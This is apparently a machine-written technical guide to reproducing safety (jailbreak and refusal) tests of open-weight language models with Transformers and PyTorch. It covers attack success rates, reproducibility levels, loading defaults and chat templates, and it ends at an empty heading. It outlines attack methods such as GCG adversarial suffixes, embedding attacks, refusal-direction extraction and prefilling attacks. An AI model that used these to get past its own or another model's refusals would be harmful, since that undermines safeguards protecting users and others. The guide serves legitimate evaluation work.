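# Reproducible safety testing of open-weight language models with Hugging Face Transformers and PyTorch

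## What a local safety test consists of, and what it means to reproduce one

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers who want to know whether such a model will help with harmful requests can test it on their own hardware. They send it a fixed list of harmful requests, collect the replies and count how many comply. That count, divided by the number of requests, is the attack success rate (ASR). Some studies instead report the refusal rate, the share of requests the model declined.

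The usual software for this work is Transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face, and PyTorch, a numerical library. Transformers contains the code that defines each model's architecture, and PyTorch does the arithmetic. According to Hugging Face's release announcement, *Transformers v5* (2025), the library covers more than 400 architectures and works with over 750,000 sets of weights on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's public repository. Other programs run models faster, but they are often compared against Transformers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), for example, used it as the reference implementation in a comparison of five such programs.

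### From the model files to the score

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its testing steps in enough detail to follow a single request through them. The study ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Defamation is one of the harmful themes, so suppose the request asks for a defamatory article about a real person.

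The harness, the program that runs the test, first loads the model. Transformers fetches the files from the Hub, reads the model's architecture from a configuration file, creates a model of the matching class and loads the downloaded weights into it. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights in the number format the developers published them in, and the choice of format can affect the replies.

Two steps then turn the request into numbers. First, a chat template, which is code stored with the model's tokenizer, puts the conversation into the format the developer used in training. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Control tokens that mark the speakers lead it to write a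 reply instead of continuing the user's message. Formats differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but the Mistral format encloses each user message between two instruction markers, while the Zephyr format puts a role marker before every message. Zhang and colleagues used each model's template as shipped and added no system prompt, the standing instruction that can precede a conversation.

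PyTorch then passes the token numbers through the model's layers on a graphics processor (GPU), in this case a single NVIDIA H200. Each layer consists of operations such as matrix multiplications, and for each operation PyTorch launches one or more kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. The last layer outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is that token's score as a candidate for the next position.

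Logits become probabilities through the softmax function. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens could open the reply to the defamation request: "I", which tends to lead to "I can't help with that", and "Sure" and "Here", which tend to lead to the article.

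| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 5.0 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| "Sure" | 4.0 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| "Here" | 2.0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, so it picks "I" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 roughly one reply in four would begin with "Sure". A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which makes the unlikely openings more common.

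The generation loop appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Hugging Face's *How to generate text* explains that the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. One different token near the start can therefore change the rest of the reply. If the logits of "I" and "Sure" had been 5.000 and 4.999, a rounding difference in a single kernel could have determined whether the model refused or complied.

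In Transformers, `generate()` runs this loop. According to Hugging Face's *Text generation*, it decodes greedily by default unless the model's settings file specifies another method. Zhang and colleagues switched sampling off explicitly. They limited each reply to 512 new tokens, based on the longer replies in a pilot, because an answer cut off midway would have counted as no answer.

The tokenizer turns the numbers back into text, and a judge labels the text. Here the judge was another language model, gpt-5-mini, which received each request and reply and classified the reply as a refusal or not. Judges make mistakes, sometimes enough to ruin the measurement. A different judge, which the same team tried for measuring attack success, flagged 61 to 70% of replies to harmless requests, and the team published only refusal rates. The refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as refusals. Llama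 refused 92 of 100 undisguised harmful requests, and Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 38.

### Why these tests favour open weights

A team that runs a model locally can keep the exact files and reload them years later. The Hugging Face Hub identifies each version of those files by a commit hash, so another team can download the same ones.

Users of a hosted service have no comparable assurance. Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints run by ten companies, and tracked the log probabilities of the reply's first token. They flagged 37 shifts too large and abrupt to be ordinary fluctuation. These are only suspected changes, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the companies that answered the team's questions declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.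 Of the 37 shifts, 34 involved open-weight models, so being able to download the weights does little for a tester who sends prompts to someone else's server. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a compliance document may not be the model that customers get.

Published attacks quickly become less effective on hosted models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after JailbreakBench released its collection of attack prompts, the success rate of those found with one method, GCG, dropped to about 5% on hosted GPT models in a June 2024 test. Safety patches are the likely reason. A team that tried to confirm the original figure after that date would have failed, and could not have gone back to an older version of the models.

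GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also shows the other advantage of local weights, access to the model's internals. The method looks for a string of tokens that makes a compliant reply more likely when added after a harmful request. It chooses which tokens to swap using gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input raises or lowers the probability of that reply. Other attacks work directly on the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its input tokens. Researchers can also read the activations, the intermediate values inside the layers, and derive from them a "refusal direction" that separates harmful from harmless prompts. A typical hosted service accepts and returns only text, so researchers can't do any of this with it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with twelve attack algorithms, concentrates on open-weight models for that reason.

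A local test can still depend on a component the tester doesn't control. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, only the judge ran on a remote service, and nobody outside that service can keep it from changing.

### Four levels of agreement

When someone repeats a test and gets "the same result", the phrase can mean four different things.

The strictest standard for reproducing a test requires every logit at every step to match bit for bit. *BlockLock* (2026), a study of how the other prompts in a batch affect a model's output, checks this by taking a SHA-256 hash of all the logits at each step. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data that, in practice, changes if even one bit changes.

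Two runs produce identical text if they choose the same tokens, even when their logits are not bitwise identical. For example, the logit of "I" might be 5.000 in one run and 5.001 in the other, and both runs still choose "I". *BlockLock* scores this level of reproducibility separately, as the share of pairs of runs with the same token sequence. Ten repetitions of a prompt make 45 pairs. If eight repetitions give one text and the other two agree on another, 28 + 1 = 29 pairs match, so the agreement is 64%.

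Reproducing a test with identical verdicts means that the judge gives each prompt the same label as before, though the wording of the responses may vary. The loosest level of reproduction allows individual verdicts to change, as long as the attack success rate (ASR) stays the same within statistical error.

A test reproduced at a stricter level is normally reproduced at the looser levels too. However, under sampling, identical logits give identical text only if the random draws are also the same, and a language model used as a judge may label the same text differently on two occasions.

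Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, divides reproducibility differently, into three "contracts": bitwise replay, task-level reproducibility and statistical reproducibility. Verma presents this scheme as the book's own synthesis. Bitwise replay here means identical tokens or identical output bytes, so it does not require the logits to match. Distinguishing matching output from matching logits is useful for finding faults, because logits can drift well before any word changes. The task-level contract is looser than requiring identical verdicts, since it lets some items change as long as the outcome stays within a tolerance fixed for the task.

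Repeat runs by Zhang and colleagues show how much reproducibility differs between the levels. With the same checkpoint, prompts and greedy decoding, only 12 to 58% of the replies were identical byte for byte, and between 1.0 and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. The team's main measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, moved by 0.01 to 0.06 across four to eight repeats per model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls the randomness of GPU computation "usually negligible" for local models. These figures support that description for the difference in refusal rates, but not for the text of the replies.

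The rate moved so little because the flips nearly cancelled. A made-up test with ten prompts shows how this happens (C stands for complied, R for refused):

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | C | R | R | C | R | R | C | R | R | R | 30% |
| Run B | C | R | R | R | C | R | R | R | C | R | 30% |

Both runs give an ASR of 30%, but four of the ten verdicts changed: prompts 4 and 7 went from compliance to refusal, and prompts 5 and 9 went from refusal to compliance. If b out of n prompts change from compliance to refusal and c change from refusal to compliance, the ASR changes by (c − b)/n, while the share of verdicts that change is (b + c)/n. The ASR therefore stays the same whenever b and c are equal, however many verdicts change.

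The word "flips" comes from work on compressed models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression typically moved benchmark accuracy by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers could change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared two compression methods whose accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points. Between them, 9.12% of the items changed from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right, for a total of 17.66%. Compressing a model is a larger change than rerunning a test, but in both cases flips in opposite directions offset each other in the accuracy score.

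Whether two compliance rates count as the same depends on the number of prompts. Three compliances in ten prompts give a 95% interval of about 11 to 60% by the Wilson method, which Zhang and colleagues used for their rates, and thirty in a hundred give about 22 to 40%. These intervals describe how far the rate might move with *other prompts* of the same kind. A rerun should agree much more closely because it uses the same prompts. If a test with greedy decoding goes from 30 to 38 compliances on the same hundred prompts, the change still needs an explanation, even though the two intervals overlap. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) asks anyone who claims this kind of reproducibility to state the criterion for agreement and the sources of randomness it covers.

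### Which level each use needs

Debugging requires runs that match bit for bit. Someone who suspects that a library update changed the results compares the logits step by step to find the first step at which they differ. After the generated texts diverge, the logits belong to different sequences, so comparing them reveals little about the cause. Audits can require an almost equally strict match, and *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) lists audit trails and per-example records among the cases where exact replay matters.

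A published attack should be checked for identical verdicts on each prompt. The claim is that these particular prompts made this particular model comply, and a matching ASR could come from a different set of successes, as in the ten-prompt example. Identical text would be stronger evidence, but a differently worded reply that still complies confirms the attack. If the original replies were sampled, one new sample can't confirm or refute the result for a prompt, so the checker has to compare how often each prompt succeeds.

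A comparison of two models should use the same prompts for both and report each model's rate with its statistical error. The difference should also be larger than what a rerun of either model produces. On one set of disguised harmful requests in the study by Zhang and colleagues, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B received different verdicts on seven prompts out of a hundred, and Llama was the one that refused in all seven (p = 0.016). Reruns flipped roughly one to four verdicts in a hundred, in both directions. Seven differences in one direction probably exceed that variation, though not by much, but two or three would not.

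The decision to release a model also depends on the rate, but measured over repeated samples, because not all users will decode greedily and a user who is refused can ask again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured a mean flip rate for refusal verdicts of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A user who keeps asking needs only one success, so the decision should also consider which prompts produced compliance at least once, which an average doesn't show. Reproducing one greedy run bit for bit would not help, because every exact copy would miss any harmful reply that the original missed.

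## Loading the model: checkpoint, library version, precision and harness defaults

A rerun has to start with the same model, but the name of a repository on the Hugging Face Hub isn't enough to determine which model a script loads. When a script loads a model in Transformers with a call such as `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf")`, it specifies only the repository's name. The library's defaults then determine the version of the files, the number format, the attention code and the hardware. These defaults depend on the checkpoint, the installed version of Transformers and sometimes the machine.

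The table lists the arguments that control these choices. Most of the defaults come from Hugging Face's *Models*, the function's reference page, and *Loading models*, a guide to the function.

| Argument | If the script omits it | Where to read the loaded value |
|---|---|---|
| `revision` | Transformers loads the latest files on the `main` branch | `model.config._commit_hash` |
| `trust_remote_code` | Transformers runs only its own model code | `type(model).__module__` |
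| `dtype` | Since v5, the checkpoint's own format; before v5, generally FP32 | `dtype` of the parameters |
| `attn_implementation` | SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention routine, or the plain "eager" version where SDPA is unavailable | `model.config._attn_implementation` |
| `device_map` | The model stays on PyTorch's default device, normally the CPU | `model.hf_device_map`, or `model.device` |
| `quantization_config` | Any quantization in the checkpoint's own configuration still applies | `model.config.quantization_config` and the memory footprint |

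### The files and the code that comes with them

The `revision` argument accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. The default, `main`, is a branch, and the model's developer can add new files to it at any time, so the same script may load different files in March and October. A tag is more stable, but the developer can move it, so only a commit hash always refers to the same files.

The tokenizer needs the same hash as the model, because a script loads it with a separate call whose `revision` argument also defaults to `main`. If the script pins only the model, it can combine old weights with a newer chat template, which changes the prompt the model receives.

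`from_pretrained` also accepts a local folder, which may have no commit hash, so the tester should record a hash of each file. Hashing the weights in memory is less reliable because, since v5, Transformers can reshape, merge or split layers while loading them. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* give the example of joining three attention matrices (query, key and value) into one. Two correct loads of the same file can therefore produce tensors with different names and shapes.

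If the checkpoint lacks weights for a layer, Transformers fills that layer with untrained values, prints a warning and continues. The model may then write nonsense. A judge is unlikely to label nonsense as harmful compliance, so the fault would lower the ASR and make the model look safer. With `output_loading_info=True`, `from_pretrained` also returns a list of missing and unexpected weights, so a script can stop if any are missing.

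Setting `trust_remote_code=True` allows Transformers to run a model repository's own Python code on the tester's machine. The Hub scans repositories for malware, but Hugging Face advises caution and recommends loading such models from a specific commit, so that the code can't change between runs. When the code is in a different repository from the weights, the `code_revision` argument pins it separately. Version 5.22.0, released in October 2026, extended this argument to every loader in the library's high-level pipelines, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In earlier versions, the pin may not have applied in some pipelines.

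The module name begins with `transformers.` when the library's own code is running and with `transformers_modules.` when the code comes from a repository.

### Default precision before and after version 5

Language models mostly use three number formats. FP32 takes four bytes per number, and FP16 and BF16 take two. BF16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision than FP16 does.

| Format | Bytes | Gap between neighbouring values from 4 to 8 | Largest value |
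|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | 0.0000005 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 2 | 0.0039 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 2 | 0.03125 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Transformers v4 generally loaded a model in FP32 if the script set no `dtype`, whatever format the developer had published. Version 5.0.0, which Hugging Face's *release notes* (2026) date to 26 January 2026, changed the default to `auto`, which loads the model in the format its developer saved. Hugging Face had already marked the change as breaking in a release candidate.

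Under `auto`, Transformers uses the format given in the checkpoint's `config.json`. If the file gives none, Transformers uses the format of the first floating-point weight in the checkpoint. The guide for v5.17 still describes this order. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists v5.22.2, of 6 November 2026, as the newest version. That patch contains two unrelated fixes, and the breaking changes listed for v5.21.0 and v5.22.0 don't affect the default either.

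If a script loads a 7-billion-parameter model published in BF16 and sets no `dtype`, the weights take 28 GB in FP32 under v4 and 14 GB in BF16 after the upgrade. The weights have the same values in both cases, because FP32 can represent every BF16 number exactly. The calculations differ, because a BF16 model rounds the results of its layers much more coarsely.

The example from the previous section, with logits of 5.000 for "I" and 4.999 for "Sure", shows how this could affect a refusal. FP32 keeps the two values distinct. The BF16 values on either side of 5 are 4.96875 and 5.03125, so in BF16 both logits round to exactly 5. The token that greedy decoding picks then depends on how the software breaks ties. Rounding in earlier layers can also change the logits.

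Both defaults are reasonable, since FP32 is closer to exact arithmetic and BF16 is what a user gets by loading this model with current defaults. But a paper that reports "default settings" without a version number leaves the precision unspecified. To repeat a v4 test that set no `dtype`, a tester on v5 needs to pass `dtype=torch.float32`. The new default does not affect studies that explicitly chose the published format, as Zhang and colleagues did.

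Loading a BF16 checkpoint in FP16 is riskier because it can change the weights. Values above 65,504 overflow to infinity, and very small ones become zero. Overflow can also occur during calculations, and v5.22.0 fixed one such case in TimesFM, a forecasting model.

Setting `dtype` explicitly has not always worked. Hugging Face's *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints*, a 2026 bug fix, describes a fault with checkpoints that contain a text model and other components, such as Qwen3.5. `AutoModelForCausalLM` attached the requested format to the whole checkpoint's configuration but then switched to the text model's configuration, losing the request. The model therefore loaded in its saved format without any warning. The same fix corrected a case where the weights had the requested format but `config.dtype` was empty. A tester should therefore read the format from the parameters,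 not the configuration.

A second check is to divide the model's size in bytes, which `get_memory_footprint()` returns, by its parameter count. The result is about 4 for FP32 and 2 for either 16-bit format. Size alone doesn't determine the precision. For example, the sample index file in Hugging Face's guide lists 28,966,928,384 bytes, which could be 7.24 billion parameters in FP32 or 14.48 billion in a 16-bit format.

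Researchers should also pin the exact library version, because `pip install transformers` fetches the newest one. With v5, Hugging Face announced that it would publish minor releases every week instead of every five weeks. The library went from v5.0 to v5.22 in 276 days, an average of one minor release every 12 or 13 days. A requirement such as "transformers 5 or later" therefore covers many versions, which can differ in more than precision.

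### Attention code and device placement

In attention, a model compares each token with the others to determine which ones matter for the next step. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, all the implementations perform the same computation in different ways. The eager version builds the full table of comparisons in memory, while FlashAttention works through it in small blocks that fit into the GPU's fast on-chip memory. The two are mathematically equivalent, but their results can differ in rounding because the operations run in a different order.

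On NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch automatically selects the fastest kernel for SDPA (scaled dot product attention), and FlashAttention is one of the candidates. Two machines can therefore run different kernels even when both use the `sdpa` setting. To control which kernel runs, a tester can run generation inside PyTorch's `sdpa_kernel` context and name the kernel there.

SDPA can't select FlashAttention for a model that Transformers v4 loaded in FP32, because FlashAttention doesn't support FP32. When v5 loads the same model in BF16, SDPA can select FlashAttention. Upgrading can therefore change both the number format and the attention kernel, even though the attention setting stays `sdpa`.

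`set_attn_implementation()` switches the attention code without reloading the model, so a tester can run the same prompts with `eager` and with `sdpa` and count how many verdicts change. Transformers can also download attention kernels from the Hub. A kernel's name can include a version, as in `org/model@v1.2.3`, and that version needs pinning just as the weights do.

Code that supplies its own attention functions or masks needs more care. A mask excludes positions that a token must not use, such as padding or later tokens. If a custom attention function has no matching mask function, Transformers passes no mask, and the model may use those positions without any error. A mask with the wrong values can have the same effect. The attention code adds a floating-point mask to the attention scores, so 0 keeps a position and minus infinity removes it, and a mask written with 1 for "keep" and 0 for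 "remove" excludes nothing.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts, have another such setting, `experts_implementation`. By default, Transformers uses a routine called `grouped_mm` if the model supports it and otherwise runs the experts one after another.

The `device_map` argument controls where the layers go. With `"auto"`, Transformers fills the GPUs first, then CPU memory, then the disk. The placement therefore depends on each machine's memory. The 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 28 GB in FP32, so on a 24 GB GPU some layers end up on the CPU. In BF16 it needs 14 GB and can fit on the GPU. Layers on the CPU run slowly and use different kernels, which can round differently.

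Assigning the whole model to one GPU prevents the loader from moving layers elsewhere. If the model doesn't fit, loading fails with an error. For a model that needs several devices, `hf_device_map` records the placement, and another team with similar hardware can pass the same map.

### Quantization changes the model under test

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, often eight or four. This normally changes their values, unlike a move from BF16 to FP32. A simple 4-bit method can represent a group of weights with whole numbers from −7 to 7 and one shared scale. If the weights are 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing by the scale and rounding gives 7, 1, −3 and 0, so the model calculates with 0.70, 0.10, −0.30 and 0.00. Practical methods choose their levels more carefully, but they still replace many different weights with a small set of values.

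A safety result for a quantized model therefore applies only to that quantized version. The compression studies in the previous section found that many answers changed even when accuracy stayed nearly the same. They counted benchmark answers rather than refusals, so they don't establish how often a refusal would flip, but they make it unsafe to assume that a 4-bit copy refuses the same requests as the original. A team that can fit only the 4-bit copy on its GPU should report it as a separate model, with the quantization method and its settings.

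Some developers publish their models already quantized. Hugging Face named gpt-oss, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of leading models released in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Omitting `quantization_config` when loading such a checkpoint doesn't produce a full-precision model, and expanding the weights to BF16 would depart from what the developer published.

Library upgrades affect quantized loading too. Version 5 removed the arguments `load_in_4bit` and `load_in_8bit`, and scripts must now pass the same choice through `quantization_config`:

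```python
quantization_config = BitsAndBytesConfig(load_in_4bit=True)
```

Someone who repairs an old script by just deleting the removed argument will test the unquantized model. Version 5.21.0 also added an option for DeepSeek-V4.1, whose expert subnetworks have 4-bit weights. According to Releasebot's summary, Transformers previously allocated these weights as 8-bit.

The same release added an 8-bit format for the cache that stores intermediate attention results during generation. The cache's precision is set separately from that of the weights, so a model with unquantized weights can run with a quantized cache.

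### How harnesses load and query the model

A harness often makes the `from_pretrained` call itself, and its defaults then override the library's. Unusually, *AdversariaLLM* requires users to choose a weight format and a quantization setting, because both can affect how well a model resists attacks. It also corrects errors in the chat templates, special tokens and context lengths of some models on Hugging Face.

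The documentation for Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), identifies a local model by a name such as `hf/openai-community/gpt2`, which contains no commit hash. Users can add settings on the command line with `-M`. According to UK AISI's *Model APIs*, Inspect passes these to the provider, the component that connects it to a particular kind of model. The provider's code then determines what happens to them, so a tester who passes a revision or a `dtype` this way should check that it reached `from_pretrained`.

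In EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, the general model class accepts and returns text, so the code for each kind of model handles tokenization. According to its documentation, the harness uses the name of the tokenizer or chat template to label its cache of prepared requests. If someone edits a template but keeps its name, the cache could still hold requests in the old format. Clearing the cache after such a change avoids the problem.

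PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, can load a model from a path, but its call to load the tokenizer passes only that path and the `trust_remote_code` setting, with no revision. Testers who load a model this way should first download a fixed commit and record its hash.

*AdversariaLLM* also compares itself with other safety harnesses, including HarmBench and garak. The table combines that comparison with the details above.

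| Harness | How it handles the model or the run | What the tester should check |
|---|---|---|
| AdversariaLLM | Requires a choice of precision and quantization; corrects templates; has its own code for batches of prompts with unequal lengths; stores the token numbers sent to the model | Library version, GPU and commit hash |
| Inspect | Passes `-M` settings to the model provider; a provider can log the raw request and response | Whether `revision` and `dtype` took effect |
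| lm-evaluation-harness | Exchanges text with the model class; labels cached requests by tokenizer or template name | Whether the cache predates a template change |
| JailbreakBench | Stores the settings needed to set up a run | Whether they include the commit hash and precision |
| HarmBench | Checks an attack string by tokenizing it apart from the rest of the prompt | Whether the full prompt produces the same tokens |
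| garak | Tracks attack effort only as the elapsed time of a whole run | The number of queries and the decoding settings |
| PyRIT | Takes reply length, temperature and top-p (a sampling cutoff) as settings | The commit behind the local path |

In the table, only *AdversariaLLM*'s forced choice guarantees a particular precision. Testers should treat precision, batch size and revision as unknown until they read them from the running program. If two harnesses give different ASRs for a model with the same name, the tester can start by comparing these values, then send one prompt through both harnesses and compare the token IDs and the first logits. A difference in the token IDs points to the template or tokenizer. If only the logits differ, the cause is in the weights, the precision or the kernels.

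### A loading script

The following script sets every argument from the first table except quantization and prints what Transformers loaded. The repository name and hash are placeholders.

```python
from collections import Counter
import torch, transformers
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

REPO = "organization/model-name"
COMMIT = "full-commit-hash"

# The tokenizer carries the chat template, so it needs the same commit.
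tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(REPO, revision=COMMIT)

model, info = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    REPO,
    revision=COMMIT,             # exact files instead of the main branch
    dtype=torch.bfloat16,        # same request under v4 and v5
    attn_implementation="sdpa",  # PyTorch still selects the kernel
    device_map={"": 0},          # whole model on GPU 0, or an error
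    trust_remote_code=False,     # only the library's own model code
    output_loading_info=True,    # also return missing weights
)

# Stop if any layer has untrained weights.
assert not info["missing_keys"], info["missing_keys"]

# Count parameters by their actual format, not by config.dtype.
formats = Counter()
for p in model.parameters():
    formats[str(p.dtype)] += p.numel()

print("transformers:", transformers.__version__)
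print("torch:", torch.__version__)
print("commit:", getattr(model.config, "_commit_hash", None))
print("model code:", type(model).__module__)
print("formats:", dict(formats))
print("attention:", model.config._attn_implementation)
print("devices:", getattr(model, "hf_device_map", model.device))
print("quantization:", getattr(model.config, "quantization_config", None))
print("bytes:", model.get_memory_footprint(return_buffers=False))
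```

In older v4 releases, the `dtype` argument is named `torch_dtype`. The attributes that begin with an underscore are internal to Transformers and may change, which is another reason to pin the library version.

For an unquantized model with 7 billion parameters, the output should show almost all of them as `torch.bfloat16` and a size of about 14 GB. Some architectures keep sensitive layers in FP32, so a few FP32 entries aren't necessarily a fault. A size near 28 GB would mean the model loaded in FP32 despite the request. If the size is well below 14 GB, the checkpoint is probably quantized, and the `quantization` line should show the method.

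## Turning a test prompt into tokens

A model receives a list of token IDs. The tester's request is often only a small part of that list, and the chat template and tokenizer add the rest. Two harnesses can therefore send the same weights different sequences for the same request, and neither will report an error.

### One request in three forms

A harness holds a request as a list of messages, each with a role and a content. This one uses a harmless question from Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the company's guide to its prompt format:

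```python
messages = [{"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of France?"}]
```

The table shows the templated string and its token IDs for Llama 3.1, with words in place of the special markers. Sanseviero's *Support Llama 3.2 conversion (text models)* lists those markers in order, starting from ID 128000.

| Part of the templated string | Added by | Token IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | Template | 128000 |
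| System header (opening marker, "system", closing marker, blank line) | Template | 128006, 9125, 128007, 271 |
| "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023", "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024" | Template | 38766, 1303, 33025, 2696, 25, 6790, 220, 2366, 18, 198, 15724, 2696, 25, 220, 1627, 10263, 220, 2366, 19, 271 |
| End-of-turn marker | Template | 128009 |
| User header | Template | 128006, 882, 128007, 271 |
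| "What is the capital of France?" | Tester | 3923, 374, 279, 6864, 315, 9822, 30 |
| End-of-turn marker | Template | 128009 |
| Assistant header | Template | 128006, 78191, 128007, 271 |

The question accounts for 7 of the 42 tokens. The template supplies the other 35, including a system message that the tester never wrote.

A tester can find most of the faults below by decoding the IDs passed to `generate()`, keeping the special tokens, and comparing the result with the developer's documented format.

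### No template, or the wrong one

If a script tokenizes the question directly, the model gets the seven question tokens and perhaps a start marker. It then continues the text as a base model would, for example by adding more questions in the same style. A judge may label such a reply a failure to comply or a failure to refuse, so the error can move the score in either direction. Hugging Face warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong control tokens but gives no figure for refusals.

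In some harnesses, the chat template is optional. According to EleutherAI's documentation, lm-evaluation-harness applies it with the `--apply_chat_template` flag. A command without that flag sends plain text.

A wrong template is harder to notice, because the replies can look normal. The Hub holds many converted copies of popular models, and their templates don't always match the original. In *Update chat_template in tokenizer_config.json*, mattjcly proposed a correction to one such copy of Llama 3.1, whose template lacked the formatting for tool calls. Transformers' own conversion script used to give Llama 3.1 a short template without the date and knowledge-cutoff lines, until Sanseviero replaced that template with a fuller one. Two people who converted the same weights, one before this change and one after, could have ended up with different prompts.

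One tokenizer can also hold several templates. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, `apply_chat_template` normally uses the one named `default`, but it switches to `tool_use` if that template exists and the script passes a list of tools. Testing the same model with and without tools may therefore change the template as well as the tools.

To check the template, a tester can print `tokenizer.chat_template` and compare its hash with that of the developer's copy at a fixed commit. The comparison should include spaces and line breaks. Templates are written in Jinja, which prints the whitespace around its commands unless the author suppresses it, and Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* warns that whitespace absent from training can harm performance. Re-indenting a template for readability may therefore change the prompt. *AdversariaLLM* used corrected templates from a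 public collection for its models where possible.

### A missing generation prompt

The assistant header in the last row of the table is the generation prompt. It marks the start of the model's reply, and `apply_chat_template` adds it only if the script sets `add_generation_prompt=True`. Without it, the model may continue the user's message. The output for a harmful request might then begin with more details of what the user wants, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

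This argument affects some Llama models, although Hugging Face names Llama as a model for which it has no effect. The template in the older conversion script always appended the header. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch posted the output of a call without the argument for a successor to Llama 3.1, and that output lacked the header. It is safest to check the last token IDs of the prompt, which for Llama 3.1 should be 128006, 78191, 128007 and 271.

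Prefilling attacks supply the first words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. They need `continue_final_message=True`, which removes the end-of-turn marker after those words. If a harness leaves the marker in place and adds a new assistant header, the model starts a new reply instead, and the test no longer measures the prefill attack. Setting both `continue_final_message=True` and `add_generation_prompt=True`, which adds the header, raises an error. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline chooses between them automatically and treats a final assistant message as a prefill.

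Reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate block before the answer. Prefilling the `content` field closes that block, so the model answers without further reasoning. To prefill the reasoning itself, the script has to name the reasoning field instead.

### System text that the template adds or drops

A paper may report "no system prompt" even though the model received one. Llama 3.1's template writes a system message with the two date lines even if the tester supplies no system message. Zhang and colleagues used the templates as shipped, so the Llama prompts in their test probably contained those lines.

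The chat template for OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a longer passage to the prompt. The template, which Carrigan revised in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, opens with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." It then adds a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level. A script can replace the identity line by passing `model_identity` and set the reasoning level by passing `reasoning_effort`. If the script doesn't set the level, it defaults to "medium".

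Some chat templates don't support a system role. Given a system message, such a template may raise an error, move the text into the user's message or drop it. To find out which, the tester can put an unusual word in the system message and search for it in the templated string.

The system message matters most when testing defences. *AdversariaLLM* describes a hypothetical model that is trained to resist attacks using one system message and then tested with another. The model may seem robust and overcautious with the first message but less so on both counts with the second, so a comparison between defences would partly reflect the choice of message.

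### Start and end tokens

The start-of-text marker often appears twice when a script formats a prompt and tokenizes it in separate steps. With `tokenize=False`, `apply_chat_template` returns a string that, for Llama 3.1, already begins with the marker. When the script passes this string to the tokenizer, the tokenizer adds a second marker because its `add_special_tokens` argument is `True` by default (Hugging Face, *Utilities for Tokenizers*). The IDs then begin 128000, 128000. Replies usually remain fluent, so the fault shows only in the IDs. Some inference engines also add the marker themselves, where the script can't detect it.

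The script can avoid duplicate special tokens by setting `tokenize=True`, which formats and tokenizes the prompt in one call, or by passing `add_special_tokens=False` when it tokenizes the formatted prompt separately, as Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* does. The right number of start markers varies by model. In Hugging Face's guide, the Mistral string starts with a marker and the Zephyr string doesn't.

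The generation loop stops only when the model produces a token on its stop list. For Llama 3 chat models, Sanseviero gives three stop tokens: 128001 (end of text), 128008 (end of a message that calls a tool) and 128009 (end of turn). Base models have only 128001. If a chat model runs with the base model's list, the loop continues after the model ends its reply with 128009, and the model may then invent another user message and answer it.

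If the harness removes special tokens when it decodes the reply, the header markers vanish but the words "user" and "assistant" stay in the text. A judge might then read a refusal, the stray word "user", a milder request and a helpful answer as a single reply. Other symptoms are that nearly every reply reaches the length limit and many contain role names. The tester should compare `model.generation_config.eos_token_id` with the developer's list and count how many replies end in a stop token. In the conversion script, the same change by Sanseviero corrected the end token and the generation settings of base models.

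### Padding and truncation

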